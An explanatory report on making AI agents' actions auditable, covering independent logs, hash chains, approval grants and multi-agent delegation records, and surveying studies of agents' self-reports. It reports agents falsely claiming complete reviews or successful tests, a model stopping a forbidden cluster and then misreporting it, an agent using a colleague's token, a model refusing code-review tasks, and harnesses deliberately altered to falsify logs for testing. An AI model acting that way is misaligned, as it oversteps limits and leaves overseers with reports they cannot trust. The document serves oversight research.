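In State E, the agent's log has a valid signature and passes every check for tampering. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, or the log entry may have been lost. A person may instead have sent the email, since the account is shared. No grant on the server covers it, but no one can decide whether it violated P-7 until another record shows who sent it.

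### Why the agent's own log cannot support the claim

Suppose the auditor has nothing but the agent's log, which lists two emails with valid approvals. At least two histories fit this log:

- the agent sent those two emails and no others, so the claim is true;
- the agent also sent a third email that nobody approved, and the log omits it, so the claim is false.

The log is identical whether or not the third email exists, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases. Only "undecidable" avoids a mistake in both, because "supported" would be wrong if the email exists and "contradicted" would be wrong if it doesn't.

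A log that only the agent and the team running it can write never supports a claim that every action complied, however long the log is. If the agent sent one unapproved email and the log omitted it, the claim would be false, but the log would be the same as if every email had complied. The omission need not be dishonest, since a software fault could also cause it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* sets a high standard, calling a claim "supported" only if it is true in every history that fits the records. Auditors ordinarily work with less than certainty, and the paper leaves aside sampling and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter). A log from a well-built harness is still some evidence that the agent complied. But somebody has to compare that log with an independent record to learn how often the harness drops an entry, so even a more modest conclusion depends on a second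 writer at some point.

### What support requires

The paper derives three necessary conditions for records to support a claim about an agent. An independent record must cover the claim, approval must be tied to the exact action, and there must be evidence beyond a valid signature that the record is complete.

Coverage fails if the agent could commit one more violation without changing any independent record. Financial auditors check for this kind of problem by testing records for occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event that happened was recorded). Comparing the agent's log with the gateway's log in both directions tests both.

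Suppose the insurer's agent logged 5,000 refusals last year, but the company that prints the insurer's letters posted 5,012 refusal letters. An auditor can find the 12 refusals missing from the log by checking each letter against it, but not by checking that each logged refusal has a letter, because they all do.

The agent must also be unable to act without the second writer recording it. If the document agent could upload files to a sharing website, the mail gateway could record every email and still miss those uploads. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes placing independent recorders at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory, and delegation. Each recorder numbers its entries in sequence, so a deleted entry leaves a gap, but the numbering can't reveal actions on a channel that no recorder watches. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require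 Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which an action cannot take effect until the system has saved a log entry for it. Instructing an agent to log its actions does not meet this standard, because a bug could let it act without logging.

The confirmation in State C was not enough to meet the approval condition because it shows only that the agent's interface recorded an event under Alvarez's account. The chat window might have asked whether to send a report to the firm's lawyer before the agent sent it to the press, and the log would contain the same confirmation. A grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash rules this out, because an email to the press wouldn't match it. For much the same reason, many firms have one person approve a payment and another make it.

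The formal argument again uses two histories. If only the agent's side recorded the approval, all the records would be the same in a second history where nobody gave it. The example takes its distinction between confirmations and grants from a draft by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. According to that draft, confirmations in an interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". It replaced the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which a working group had adopted. The new draft is still unfinished and creates no legal duty. The rule that a person must approve each attachment comes from the firm's own policy.

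A person doesn't have to approve each email separately. Permission to send ten named documents to one recipient can be checked just as well, and repeated approval requests may encourage people to click without reading.

The completeness condition matters because vendors often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the links that follow. A signature identifies who vouched for the entries. Neither reveals an action that was never logged, because the logged entries still match. An outside party with a copy of the latest hash can detect later rewriting, but that copy also covers only the entries the firm submitted. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a similar limit for its own logs. Once an attacker controls the agent's computer, the system can protect older entries but can't guarantee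 that new ones are true.

In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) deliberately caused this kind of loss. The system in the experiment decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may go ahead and adds every decision to a hash chain in a database. Shaw changed a setting so that the database confirmed each entry before writing it to disk, then crashed the database in five runs. Seven decisions disappeared after the requesting software had received them, with at least one lost in every run. All the chains still passed verification, because a chain without its latest entries is still valid. Shaw detected the losses by comparing the chain with what the requesting software had recorded.

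### Why refuting a claim is easier than supporting it

Suppose an agent sent 400 emails with attachments in March, and the claim is that all of them were approved. One unapproved email disproves the claim, even if the firm has lost the records of the other 399. To support the claim, an auditor has to match all 400 emails to approvals and establish that the agent sent no other emails with attachments that month.

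The absence of an entry from a log can refute a claim only if the log is complete. The violation in State C was the lack of a grant. The State D email also lacked a grant, but the verdict was different because the server's log had a gap.

A firm that expects occasional mistakes could claim instead that a person approved at least 99% of the emails. One exception wouldn't refute that, but the firm would still need the gateway's log. It can't calculate a percentage without knowing the total, and the unrecorded emails might be the ones that nobody approved.

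Defending one decision is easier than supporting a claim about all of them. The email in State B met the policy, and the firm can show this from three separately written records, even though its general claim about March is false. To answer the customer with the stolen laptop, the insurer needs good records of that customer's claim, preferably from more than one writer, but it doesn't have to prove that its agent's log is complete for the year.

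### How far the assumptions hold

The proofs assume that second writers accurately record whatever passes through them. In practice a second writer can fall short, as in the email example, where the authorisation server lost an hour of its log and the gateway identified an account but not who was using it.

With the database on its safer setting, Shaw tested the decision system's record-keeping by crashing, freezing, slowing or disconnecting components across 70 runs while software sent 155,946 requests. Every decision that reached the requesting software was in the chain. But the chain also contained 287 decisions that never reached the software, and another 4,548, or 3.6% of all decisions, that arrived after a two-second deadline. Software that refuses to act without a timely answer would have dropped those actions, although the chain might show that the system allowed them. An auditor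 can therefore use such a chain as a list of decisions, but needs other evidence to prove that an action took place.

The product's default setting does the opposite. If no answer arrives, the action goes ahead and the product records that it ran without a decision. Shaw's results come from one laptop, and Shaw built both the system and the program that checked it. The tests excluded operators who deliberately delete entries and actions that bypass the system.

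Some records are more independent of the agent than others. In the email example, other teams at the same firm run the server and the gateway. Their records protect against a faulty agent, but a customer or regulator may want a record from someone outside the firm. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service an agent calls sign a receipt. The receipt contains the result, the time, and hashes of the request and response. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The agent and the company that runs it can't forge a receipt because they don't hold the service's signing key.

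Figuera acknowledges that an agent that calls no service leaves no receipt, that a service could collude with the agent's operator, and that services currently have no reason to take part. The proposal also suits payments better than refusals. When the insurer's agent refuses a claim, it may change only the insurer's own database, and the refusal letter may be the only record outside the company.

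Both papers cover only policies that a computer can check against recorded facts. Nian and colleagues treat checking a rule such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer" as an open problem. The insurer's exception for customers who report late "for good reason" is hard to check for the same reason. Records could show that a claims handler opened the hospital letter and accepted or rejected the excuse, but not whether that judgment was right. The policy itself may also be at fault, as in Robodebt, where complete records would only have shown that the system followed an unlawful rule.

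Records also can't settle some facts about people. Even a perfect set would show that Alvarez approved a named attachment for a named recipient, but not that Alvarez read the attachment or understood the consequences. Likewise, the missing grant in State C doesn't prove that Alvarez wanted the email stopped. The verdict is that the email violated P-7, and a court would have to decide separately whether anyone is legally liable.

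Neither paper tests its full method on a working agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* suggests doing so by planting known violations, deleting some of the fields or logs, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict. The proofs don't depend on such a test, but without one it is unclear how often real organisations could obtain the records or how long a check would take.

Additional records also create a privacy problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete audit trail may contain health records or confidential legal material, and that showing it to auditors or partners may break the rules it is meant to show compliance with. A second writer can reduce this risk by keeping only what the decision rule needs. To check P-7, the gateway needs to store the attachment's hash but doesn't need to store the attachment itself.

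### When several companies' agents share a decision

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user wants a refund but doesn't know which of the three agents made the mistake.

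Each company might be able to show that its agent carried out the request it received. If the user's own agent left out the word "cheap", the other two may have done nothing wrong. The important evidence is therefore what each agent passed to the next. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that every party keep its own records and link them with an identifier that travels with the request. A delegation record would include who gave authority to whom, for what task and within what limits. An auditor could then compare the handovers and find which agent left out the price limit.

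The proposal is a draft by two individuals and not an adopted standard. The draft states that it doesn't solve cases where a service refuses to record what happened or where all the companies collude.

When an agent at one company hands over to an agent at another, both sides also need to sign the record. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) considers an attacker who steals the signing key on the receiving agent's side. If only that side signs, the attacker can forge an instruction from the other company's agent. Requiring both signatures prevents this. Simpler linked records are adequate when one organisation controls all the agents.

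*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) is more pessimistic about such chains. It argues that the decision can't be recorded at any single moment because it emerges from many smaller ones. The evidence is scattered across logs in different formats, and some of those logs disappear when a task ends. Responsibility is also unclear, because the agent that assigns the work has no access to the other agents' reasoning, and those agents have no view of the whole task.

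Solozobov scores systems by how many of six kinds of evidence they produce without extra logging. Systems that follow fixed rules score five, and multi-agent systems built on language models score zero. These scores are one researcher's analysis, not measurements, and they don't apply to a simple agent working alone. Solozobov concludes that nobody can attribute responsibility in a chain of agents unless the agents share a protocol for tracing decisions. That seems too strong, because in the flight example, a log of what the user's agent received and sent would be enough to show whether it dropped the price limit.

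Some attribution may be possible even after logs disappear. Nian and colleagues report a method that hides statistical marks in the text each agent writes. In groups of four to six agents, it matched 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. After the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it still identified the right agent 21% to 24% of the time, compared with at most about 4% for the other methods they tried. The marking has to be set up before the agents start work, and it can be used to identify which agent wrote a passage but not to determine whether the passage followed a policy.

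Solozobov's point about vendors is harder to answer. An organisation can't force a commercial model supplier to reveal which limits its system checked before responding, so the organisation may have only its own log of the exchange.

Linking the companies' records can also reduce users' privacy, because the identifier that lets an auditor follow a request from one company to the next can let those companies track the user. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service where the services don't need to match their records. Another possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that could show that a chain of delegation followed a policy without revealing the chain's contents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that such methods are well studied for simpler credentials, but that researchers have yet to establish what the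 methods can prove about chains with several issuers, or with how much overhead. Nian and colleagues add that it is still an unsolved problem how several companies could reach a joint verdict when none of them holds the complete record.

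## Measurements of the records that agent software keeps

The proof that a claim about an agent needs a second writer applies to any agent, but it doesn't establish whether an organisation's software already has one, how often ordinary logs leave something out, or whether a careful reader would notice. Researchers have started to measure these things by reading the code of agent software and running it. The most detailed of these studies, *Hearsay* by Dai and colleagues, examines agents that write and repair computer code.

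### What sixteen frameworks keep

Dai and colleagues audited one fixed version of each of sixteen open-source frameworks for coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen frameworks keep nothing designed for an audit and at most save files that let the agent resume its work. The other three keep a log that the software adds to without rewriting earlier entries, but only the software writes to it.

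A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that met the standard. No person checked these particular verdicts, so both models may have missed something.

The result describes the logging that comes with the frameworks. A company can add its own, and an insurer's claims database and letter-printing system may already keep a second record. The sample also lacks closed products. The researchers left out Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, because its source code isn't public.

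A developer might first improve the log by adding a hash chain. To test this, the researchers modified a coding tool called aider to keep a hash chain and falsify its own record as it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a false statement that every test had passed. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check, because the software had calculated the hashes from the false entries.

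### Tool calls missing from an orderly record

SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, leaves gaps in its records even when nobody tampers with them. It accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. The record continues with the single call that the model sends next, so every entry is true and nothing seems to be missing.

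Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent 28 times with GPT-5.5. The model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from the records of 19 runs. SWE-agent had rejected 21 because the model sent several at once and 14 because they contained a setting it doesn't accept. The other two are unexplained.

The rejected calls never ran, so the record omits only what the agent tried to do. Those attempts may still matter in a dispute. For example, the insurer's agent might ask for the customer's hospital letter and refuse the claim in the same reply. If the harness rejects both calls and the agent then sends only the refusal, it would appear from the log that the agent never tried to read the letter.

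Only 33 of the study's 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. The number also depended on the model. The study's checks found misleading records in 4 of 28 SWE-agent runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. The checks ignore some small omissions, so they flagged only 15 of the 19 incomplete GPT-5.5 records. An organisation that switches to a new model could therefore get a less complete log, even if nobody changes the logging code.

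### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues studied what a reader can learn from a record by giving five harnesses fourteen tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from real software incidents, and six came from a standard collection of bug reports. The harnesses used models from three companies in turn, for a total of 364 runs of up to seven minutes each.

Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the records, along with the failing test from the start of the run and the code change from the end, which the researchers had recorded separately. Volunteers repeated parts of the exercise.

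Given the records, Claude correctly named the fault in 91% of the first 140 runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. Given only the final code, none exceeded 17%. Five people each read one record per task, and a majority of them named the fault in 11 of 14 tasks. The exact percentages depend on the grader. The strictest of three grading models accepted only 72% of Claude's answers.

The models were much worse at judging their evidence. They had to quote passages in support of each answer and mark whether anything other than the agent's own words backed up each passage. Claude marked 87% of its quotations as supported, but a mechanical check found support for only 69%. The figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 96% and 41% for Gemini. Even the lower figures count tool output saved by the harness itself as support. If an organisation uses a model to review its agent's logs, the review may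 present the agent's claims as confirmed facts.

The researchers also altered 115 records by removing, changing or adding one entry. They refined these alterations until Claude could hardly tell an altered record from the original when it saw them side by side. Each reader then saw one version at a time.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
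| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but flagged two in five clean records. Claude did best overall, but even with its 5% false alarm rate, most of the records it flags would be clean where tampering is rare. If 10 of an organisation's 1,000 records had been altered, Claude would flag about 5 of them and about 50 clean ones.

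Asking directly whether a record is faithful helps expose some falsehoods. When the researchers asked this about aider's falsified records, Claude identified all 14 false statements about the tests. When they asked only what had happened, it quoted the false statement as the agent's own report every time. The direct question didn't help with missing replies. Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones.

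### Comparing the log with a second record

Dai and colleagues built a second logger that the harness could not alter or bypass. Its log included every message between the harness and the model, every program the agent started and every file the agent changed. Software then compared this log with the harness's own record. Entries found only in the log had been omitted from the record, and those found only in the record had been invented or changed.

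The fairest test used 84 new runs driven by GPT-5.5, with the comparison rules fixed in advance. The software caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean records. It also correctly reported that calls were missing from 15 SWE-agent records. One of the two alterations it missed changed a test result at the end of a run. The harness never sent that result back to the model, so the ledger did not contain its text.

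An earlier test suggests that setting up such a comparison takes work. The software caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms came from a run's last tool output, which has no counterpart in the ledger. The researchers added exceptions after reading the records, and the false alarms fell to 1. An organisation will probably need to make similar adjustments for each log format.

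The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to insert a false entry into each of 100 records without detection. The check caught all 65 entries that used new wording. The other 35 reused genuine sentences from the same record, and the original check missed all of them. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers made a one-line correction to the check, and the corrected version caught all of the next 50.

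In a harder case, the harness reported to the model that a failed test had passed and wrote the same false result in its record, so the messages between the two matched the record. But the ledger also held the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred. A second writer for the insurer's agent would likewise need to record what happened in the claims database as well as the model's output.

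The benefit came from the automatic comparison. Just giving the ledger to the models that read the records did not make them better at identifying the fault.

The organisation that runs the agent controls this ledger, so an outsider may want another copy. For the 84 runs, the researchers obtained the model supplier's stored copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger. In later runs with two other harnesses, the supplier returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. The researchers collected the copies for the 84 runs within 24 hours, whereas a customer may complain months later.

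### From coding tasks to disputed decisions

None of these runs led to a real dispute, and the coding tasks had clearer answers than many business decisions. A coding test either passes or fails, and anyone can compare the code before and after, but there is no equivalent test for whether a week in hospital was a "good reason" to report a theft late.

The finding about hash chains should carry over to other agents, because it depends on who writes the log, not on the task. The detection rates may not carry over, and nobody has tested whether a claims database and a mail gateway would expose a false log as reliably as the ledger did. The researchers also planted the false entries themselves, so the results do not show how often agent software invents entries in ordinary use.

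### Security faults as indirect evidence

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues report that an automated scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of which the scanner rated critical. About 64% involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it, which could let an attacker run commands or extract data.

The paper argues that a system with such weaknesses can't produce trustworthy records, though it accepts that its findings are only proxy evidence. The argument has some merit, since an attacker who takes over an agent may be able to alter its log. But a program can accept dangerous input and still record every action accurately, and a secure program may keep no log at all. The scan also did not check whether the projects recorded approvals, versions or the data behind a decision.

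The 617 results are also warnings, not confirmed faults, and the scanner placed only 134 in its highest confidence category. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version on another project, OpenClaw, it produced 680 warnings and then classified 615 as probable false alarms. They also developed the scanner themselves. The sixteen-framework audit is better evidence about record-keeping because it checked for the records directly.

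### Records of versions and approvals

Even a perfect log of the laptop refusal would not show who had allowed the agent to refuse claims. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record that links technical changes to the people who authorised them. Its example is a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running that day, what instructions it had, who approved it and on what conditions. In many organisations this information is scattered across test logs, configuration files and emails.

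A free software library collects records in one hash-chained log. The library automatically records events such as a training run, a test or a new release. Risk and compliance staff can add approvals, exceptions to normal controls and formal statements without writing code. An investigator can retrieve all the entries about one version in order.

This would help the insurer answer two of a challenger's questions, namely which version made the decision and by whose authority. It covers much less of what happened during a particular run. Nian and colleagues point out that the proposal covers a model's life from training to monitoring but leaves out an agent's tool calls, retries and handoffs. An insurer would need both kinds of record, with the same version number in each to link them.

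Ojewale and colleagues built the library to show that the idea is practical, and they leave the question of how auditors would use it to future research. They acknowledge that a sequence of events doesn't establish cause. If complaints rose after a change to the instructions, the log would show the order of events but not whether the change caused the increase.

They are too optimistic when they write that an auditor can replay the hash chain to confirm that nobody has cut the log short. Shaw's crash tests showed that a chain still verifies after losing its newest entries. The approval entries need separate protection, because whoever runs the tool enters the approver's name and reasons, so the entries are only as reliable as the controls on who can use it.

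### When only the text survives

Logs can become separated from an agent's work even if nobody loses them. An employee may paste the text into an email, or a company may remove names and other details before sharing a file. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an auditor can still identify the author from hidden statistical marks.

Each agent has a secret key that makes certain word choices slightly more likely. The effect is too small for a reader to notice, but it adds up over a passage. An auditor who holds the keys calculates which agent's pattern best fits each short stretch of text and marks a boundary where the best match changes.

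The method assigned most of the text to the right agent, but it did much worse at the harder task of finding the agent responsible for a failure after the researchers had removed all the names. An investigator could use such a result to decide where to look first, but not to assign blame, because it would be wrong more than three times in four.

The method also relies on every agent to apply its marks honestly. Knowing which agent wrote the letter can't recover the two dates behind the laptop refusal if nobody saved them.

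### What the records cost in time and storage

Checking and logging an agent's actions can add little delay. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, which some of them developed. The program checks each tool call before it runs, can hold it for a person to approve, and signs a record of the result. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Few users would notice this, because a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The logging proxy in *Hearsay* added about 1 millisecond.

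False alarms could add more time than the logging. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in the test, but it raised an alarm on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If a claim needed 20 tool calls and the false alarms were independent, about 21% of claims would trigger at least one, and someone would have to review each of those claims.

A system that handles many calls at once may also reach a limit on decisions per second. Shaw's system saves each decision before it answers, and writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision when the load was low. One customer organisation could make a median of 58.5 decisions per second before delays became too long, but only 19.4 in one of five tests. Either rate would be ample for the insurer, whose 50,000 claims a year would average about one tool call every three seconds even if each claim needed 200 calls. A bank that checks card payments could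 exceed the limit.

The amount of storage a log needs depends heavily on its format. Dai and colleagues calculated that their ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, so keeping both would roughly double the total. The ledger they built was 2.78 times the size of the records, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version. Ojewale and colleagues warn that a busy system can produce millions of records, which people can't use without tools to search and summarise them.

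### Privacy and deletion

If the insurer's agent reads a hospital letter, a full log of its messages will include the letter, and a second component that logs the same messages will create another copy. Nian and colleagues recognise that detailed records can conflict with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, under which organisations should hold only the personal data they need. They suggest redaction, encryption and limited access, but have not established which of these would leave the records good enough for an audit.

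Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing details about an event, such as its time and type, rather than the full text. Their library can save a hash of each request and reply, while a separate log with tighter access holds the content. They advise recording who looks at the logs, and warn that logging should not become an excuse to monitor staff or customers.

A hash works well for confirming that a document is the one the agent used, provided that somebody still has the document. It is a poor substitute for the two dates in the laptop claim, because neither the customer nor a reviewer can read a date from a hash. It also hides the dates poorly unless the system mixes in a secret value, because anyone with the log could hash every day in the year and look for a match. The insurer therefore has to keep the few facts that decided the claim in readable form and restrict access to them.

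Deletion is harder when a log is meant to be permanent. In Shaw's design, each link in the chain depends on the full entry, including the data the agent submitted. If the insurer later removed a customer's medical details, the chain would fail verification, and an auditor could not easily tell lawful deletion from tampering. The ledger in *Hearsay* calculates each link from a hash of the content instead, so an organisation could in principle delete the content, keep the hash and still verify the chain, although the researchers' database blocks all deletions. Before launching the agent, the insurer would need to choose a design that allows deletion.

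## Experiments on agents' accounts of their own work

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short message about what it did. Many people read that message and never open the log, which may run to hundreds of entries. If a customer later challenges a refusal, the insurer may also ask the agent why it refused. Both accounts are self-reports, and they can be wrong in different ways. An agent might claim to have read a hospital letter that it never opened, which a complete log would disprove. It might also describe every action correctly but give a false reason for its decision. A log can't show whether the reason is true, because it doesn't record what caused the decision.

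### Claims to have done the work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often agents claim work they have not done. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks that each ask an agent to review a large set of files and write a short report. Three involve code: a security audit, a check of cloud infrastructure and a decision on whether payment software is ready for release. The other two are a check of 240 mathematical proofs and a work plan drawn from 519 documents. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a backup job that fails without warning.

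Twelve models did each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs. The instructions asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to exaggerate. For the eight commercial models, the researchers also confirmed that every set of files was small enough for the model to process at once.

Software searched the transcript of each run for lines that appear in only one file, to determine which files the agent had read. A file counted as read if even one of its unique lines reached the agent. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of unread files.

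Agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). In 80.4% of those runs, the report misled the reader, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the unread files. Every model produced misleading reports in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 usually did not mention the unread files, while Opus 5 either disclosed them or claimed to have read everything.

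| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

An agent's claim that its review was complete was therefore weak evidence that it was. At most 47% of these claims were true (366 of 775, if all 366 agents that read from every file made the claim). Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read from every file.

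Unread files explain most of that difference. Across the incomplete runs, agents missed 57.5% of defects, almost the same share as in the runs where they falsely claimed to have finished. Agents that admitted gaps missed the most, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. But a reader who knows that a review is incomplete can ask for the rest.

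Delegating parts of the work to other agents helped somewhat. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited delegation. Requiring it raised the share of defects reported from 50% to 70% and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, out of 600 in each condition. The number of misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183, although they made up a larger share of the incomplete reviews (94%, compared with 81% without delegation).

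An agent can also open a file without checking it properly. The researchers gave a model a flawed proof and asked it to sign off on it. In some runs, the model restated the flawed step in its correct form, then certified that it had checked the argument line by line. A log would record that the model read the file, so comparing the report with the log would not reveal this mistake.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, though they did not test this. They note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The three later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more candid about what they had left out.

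The rates probably overstate how often agents make false claims about simpler work. The researchers chose large sets of files because smaller ones did not reliably produce false claims, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. A claims agent with six documents to read may do much better. The insurer can check this easily by comparing the documents its agent says it read with those it opened.

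False claims also appear in tests that check whether the agent completed the task. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps. Among agents designed to state when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success. Language models that judged the runs tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success.

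### What a short report leaves out

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 recorded sessions of software developers using coding agents outside the laboratory. They compared the agents' final reports with the logs where both existed. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. A language model inferring the kinds of action the agent had taken from the report alone recovered about a fifth of the log.

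Much of this omission is unavoidable, because nobody would read a summary as long as the log. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. The amount left out was also a poor predictor of whether the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where that happened, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions.

Agents' choices about what to mention cause more problems. About a third of the claims concerned results, such as "all tests pass", and the log may contain no evidence for them. In one session, an agent made that claim after only searching through the test files, without running any tests. Another agent wrote that it had created a request to merge its code, but its log showed only that it had inspected earlier work.

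Reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan when the agent had departed from it. If the insurer's agent plans to check the dates, ask the customer about the delay and then decide, but skips the second step, this evidence suggests that its report is more likely to resemble the plan than a report from an agent that kept to its plan would be. The measure is coarse because it compares broad types of action, such as reading and writing, and it doesn't show that the agent meant to mislead anyone.

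Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false, using a language model to compare them with the log. They then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model agreed with the human coder on only 56% of them and accepted 67% of the claims, whereas the human accepted 36%. They therefore drew no conclusion about the rate of false claims. Dai and colleagues found that models were similarly lenient when they judged the evidence in agents' logs. An organisation should therefore compare a model reviewer's verdicts with those of human reviewers before relying on its approval.

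### Attempts to make reports more honest

The simplest remedy is to change the instructions. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 invented tasks in which a tool had already failed. For example, an attachment was missing or a program had crashed. The models could see the failure and only had to report it. They responded under three sets of instructions, and people graded the 3,600 responses.

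| Instruction | Falsely claimed success | Invented a detail | Gave a useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and make no unsupported claims | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation, next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The four-field form worked well for all six models. However, every task involved a failure, so the experiment can't show whether the form would make agents too cautious when a tool has worked. Most of the false claims also came from tasks where the user pressed the agent, for instance by demanding a choice between two answers. The three models tested first already made almost no false claims when the request was neutral. Zhu and colleagues do not report having a second person grade the same responses.

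The form worked less well when the agent had broken a rule. In October 2026, *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram) tested four models on tasks with simulated tools, where one fact determined whether an action was allowed. In one task, an agent had to reduce a company's cloud bill. It learned that another team had reserved a cluster of computers and that it was not allowed to stop the cluster. One model, Muse, stopped it anyway, then asked for permission as though the cluster were still running. The owner refused, and Muse reported that the refusal had prevented it from reducing the bill.

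After learning the decisive fact, the models took the forbidden action in 2% to 13% of runs. Depending on the model, 5% to 71% of the reports that followed were false. Reports were false in 70% of the cases where the model asked for permission after acting, and in 8% of the others. That gap is partly due to Muse, which often asked late and misreported about 70% of its violations whether it asked or not. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, a false report was still 2.8 times as likely after a late request.

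The researchers then tried several ways to make the agents' final reports more honest. Giving an agent a true list of its actions just before it wrote the report reduced false reports only from 80% to 71% in cases with a late request. The agents already had the facts, so repeating them added little. Simply reminding agents to check the report against their actions made false reports more common.

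A version of the four-field form reduced Muse's false reports after late requests from 76% to 30%, but raised gpt-oss's from 13% to 40% in cases without a late request. One example may explain the increase. The agent had used a colleague's personal access token, but answered the form's question about limitations by writing that no step had encountered a policy violation. Without the question, it might not have made this false statement. The statement may have been a mistake, because the researchers found little sign in gpt-oss's internal activity that it had registered the decisive fact.

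Preventing the forbidden action worked better than correcting the report. In one arrangement, software screened each proposed action, redirected the agent after the first warning and referred later warnings to an approver. Across three models, this cut misreported violations from 9.6% to 1.1% of test cases. The models were fairly small, and another language model labelled the reports, although its labels agreed well with separate blind checks. The lesson for insurers is to give the log to the person who reviews the report, since giving it to the agent changed little.

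### Whether visible reasoning shows the cause

Some laws entitle people to know which factors actually produced a decision, so an accurate list of actions may not be enough. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this text looks like a ready-made explanation.

Researchers have doubted models' accounts of their own reasoning for several years. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added cues to questions, such as a suggested answer. If removing a cue changes the model's answer, the cue influenced it. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on newer models designed to reason at length. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that both groups found models frequently followed a cue without mentioning it. Other researchers altered the written reasoning, for example by cutting it short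 or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the altered part.

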